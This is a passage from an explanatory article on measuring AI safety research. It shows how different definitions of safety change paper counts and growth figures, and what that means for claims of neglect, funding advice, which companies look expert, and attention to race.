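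Similar percentages can mislead too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 papers using 216 keywords and a language model. It found 2,874 papers purely on safety, or 2.8% of the total, and another 609 that mixed safety with ethics, which bring the share to 3.4%. Silva's figure of 3.1% falls within that range, but the match is probably a coincidence. *Mind the Gap!* counts robustness and explainability as safety, and Silva mostly doesn't. The two collections also differ, since *Mind the Gap!* includes workshops and leaves out the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS.

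A fair comparison applies different definitions to the same papers. Silva's figures allow this because the study counted ethics papers in the same ten conferences. Its ethics class includes bias, privacy and misinformation, all of which would count as safety research under the Safety Conception.

| What counts as safety research | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
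| Silva's safety class | 0.5% | 6.4% | 2,182 |
| Silva's safety and ethics classes together | 5.1% | 12.4% | 6,408 |

The wider definition nearly triples the size of the field and reduces the measured growth in its share from 13-fold to about 2.4-fold. It still leaves out the reliability class, which includes the X-ray detector.

Studies that use nearly the same definition of safety research get similar counts. Silva and the conference study both found a safety share of 1.5% in 2023, and their figures for 2025 were 6.4% and 6.1%. Both used models from DeepSeek, so they probably share some mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the counts are accurate.

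### Claims of neglect

ETO described safety research as "still a drop in the bucket" of AI research, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* drew a similar conclusion from an earlier edition. ETO's broad definition strengthens this claim, because if it includes only 2% or 3% of AI articles, most narrower definitions would include fewer in the same collection.

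But a small share doesn't necessarily mean safety is neglected, because nobody knows what share would be enough. The share also varies by venue. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, one in twelve accepted papers was about safety, even under a narrow definition.

Claims about particular countries need more care. By ETO's figures, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. But ETO's *Documentation* warns that the data cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and leave out unpublished military and commercial research. The figures therefore can't show how much safety work Chinese researchers do in Chinese. Chinese output in ETO's data grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American output.

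Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study are about AI control. The study warns against concluding that the topic is almost abandoned, since much safety work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts. Silva also counted only main-track papers and left out the tracks for data sets and benchmarks, where one would expect many safety tests.

A large number of papers doesn't show that a problem is under control. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, added those that cited at least three of them and that a language model classified as safety research, and now lists close to 4,000. Its compiler, a newcomer to the field, thought that most were not substantive and existed mainly to advance academic careers. That is one person's impression, but counting the papers can't show whether it is wrong.

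### Funding and advice

A funder's view of the field depends on the count it uses. In the conference study, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 were linked to an organisation or funder that the study lists as dedicated to safety. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were. The study concludes that funders should now care more about the quality and relevance of research than about adding papers and researchers. That advice may be good, but much of the trend depends on how few papers the study counted as safety research in 2019. Under ETO's definition, thousands of researchers with no connection to those organisations were already doing safety research that year.

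Funders can also influence the counts they later use. Toner and Acharya chose their three areas partly from a list of example topics for a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research. If Open Philanthropy used their results to check whether its topics covered the field, the results would partly reflect those same topics.

The wording of a call for proposals directly affects who can apply, as when the US National Science Foundation excluded work on adversaries. The X-ray detector would be eligible under a call that used ETO's definition but not under one that used Silva's, although the same formula could be funded under Silva's if it were applied to a chatbot.

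The definition also affects which companies seem to be experts. IBM, Robert Bosch and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. In the conference study, OpenAI's researchers appear on 74 safety papers and Anthropic's on 51. A minister who consulted the most productive companies would get different advice depending on which data they used.

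Inviting people from only the safety community or only the ethics community is unlikely to bring in the other's views. *Mind the Gap!* found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. In the 2026 map, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of papers as not engaging substantially with the other field.

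Silva argues that under the narrow definition, some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. These counts partly reflect how the papers were classified, but where papers were published doesn't depend on the classification. Of 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Someone looking for safety advisers at the machine-learning conferences would seldom meet researchers who write about race.

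The same narrow definition guides many AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards or hold back a model. According to Silva, most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework requires an ethics committee to review any risk of large-scale unlawful discrimination.
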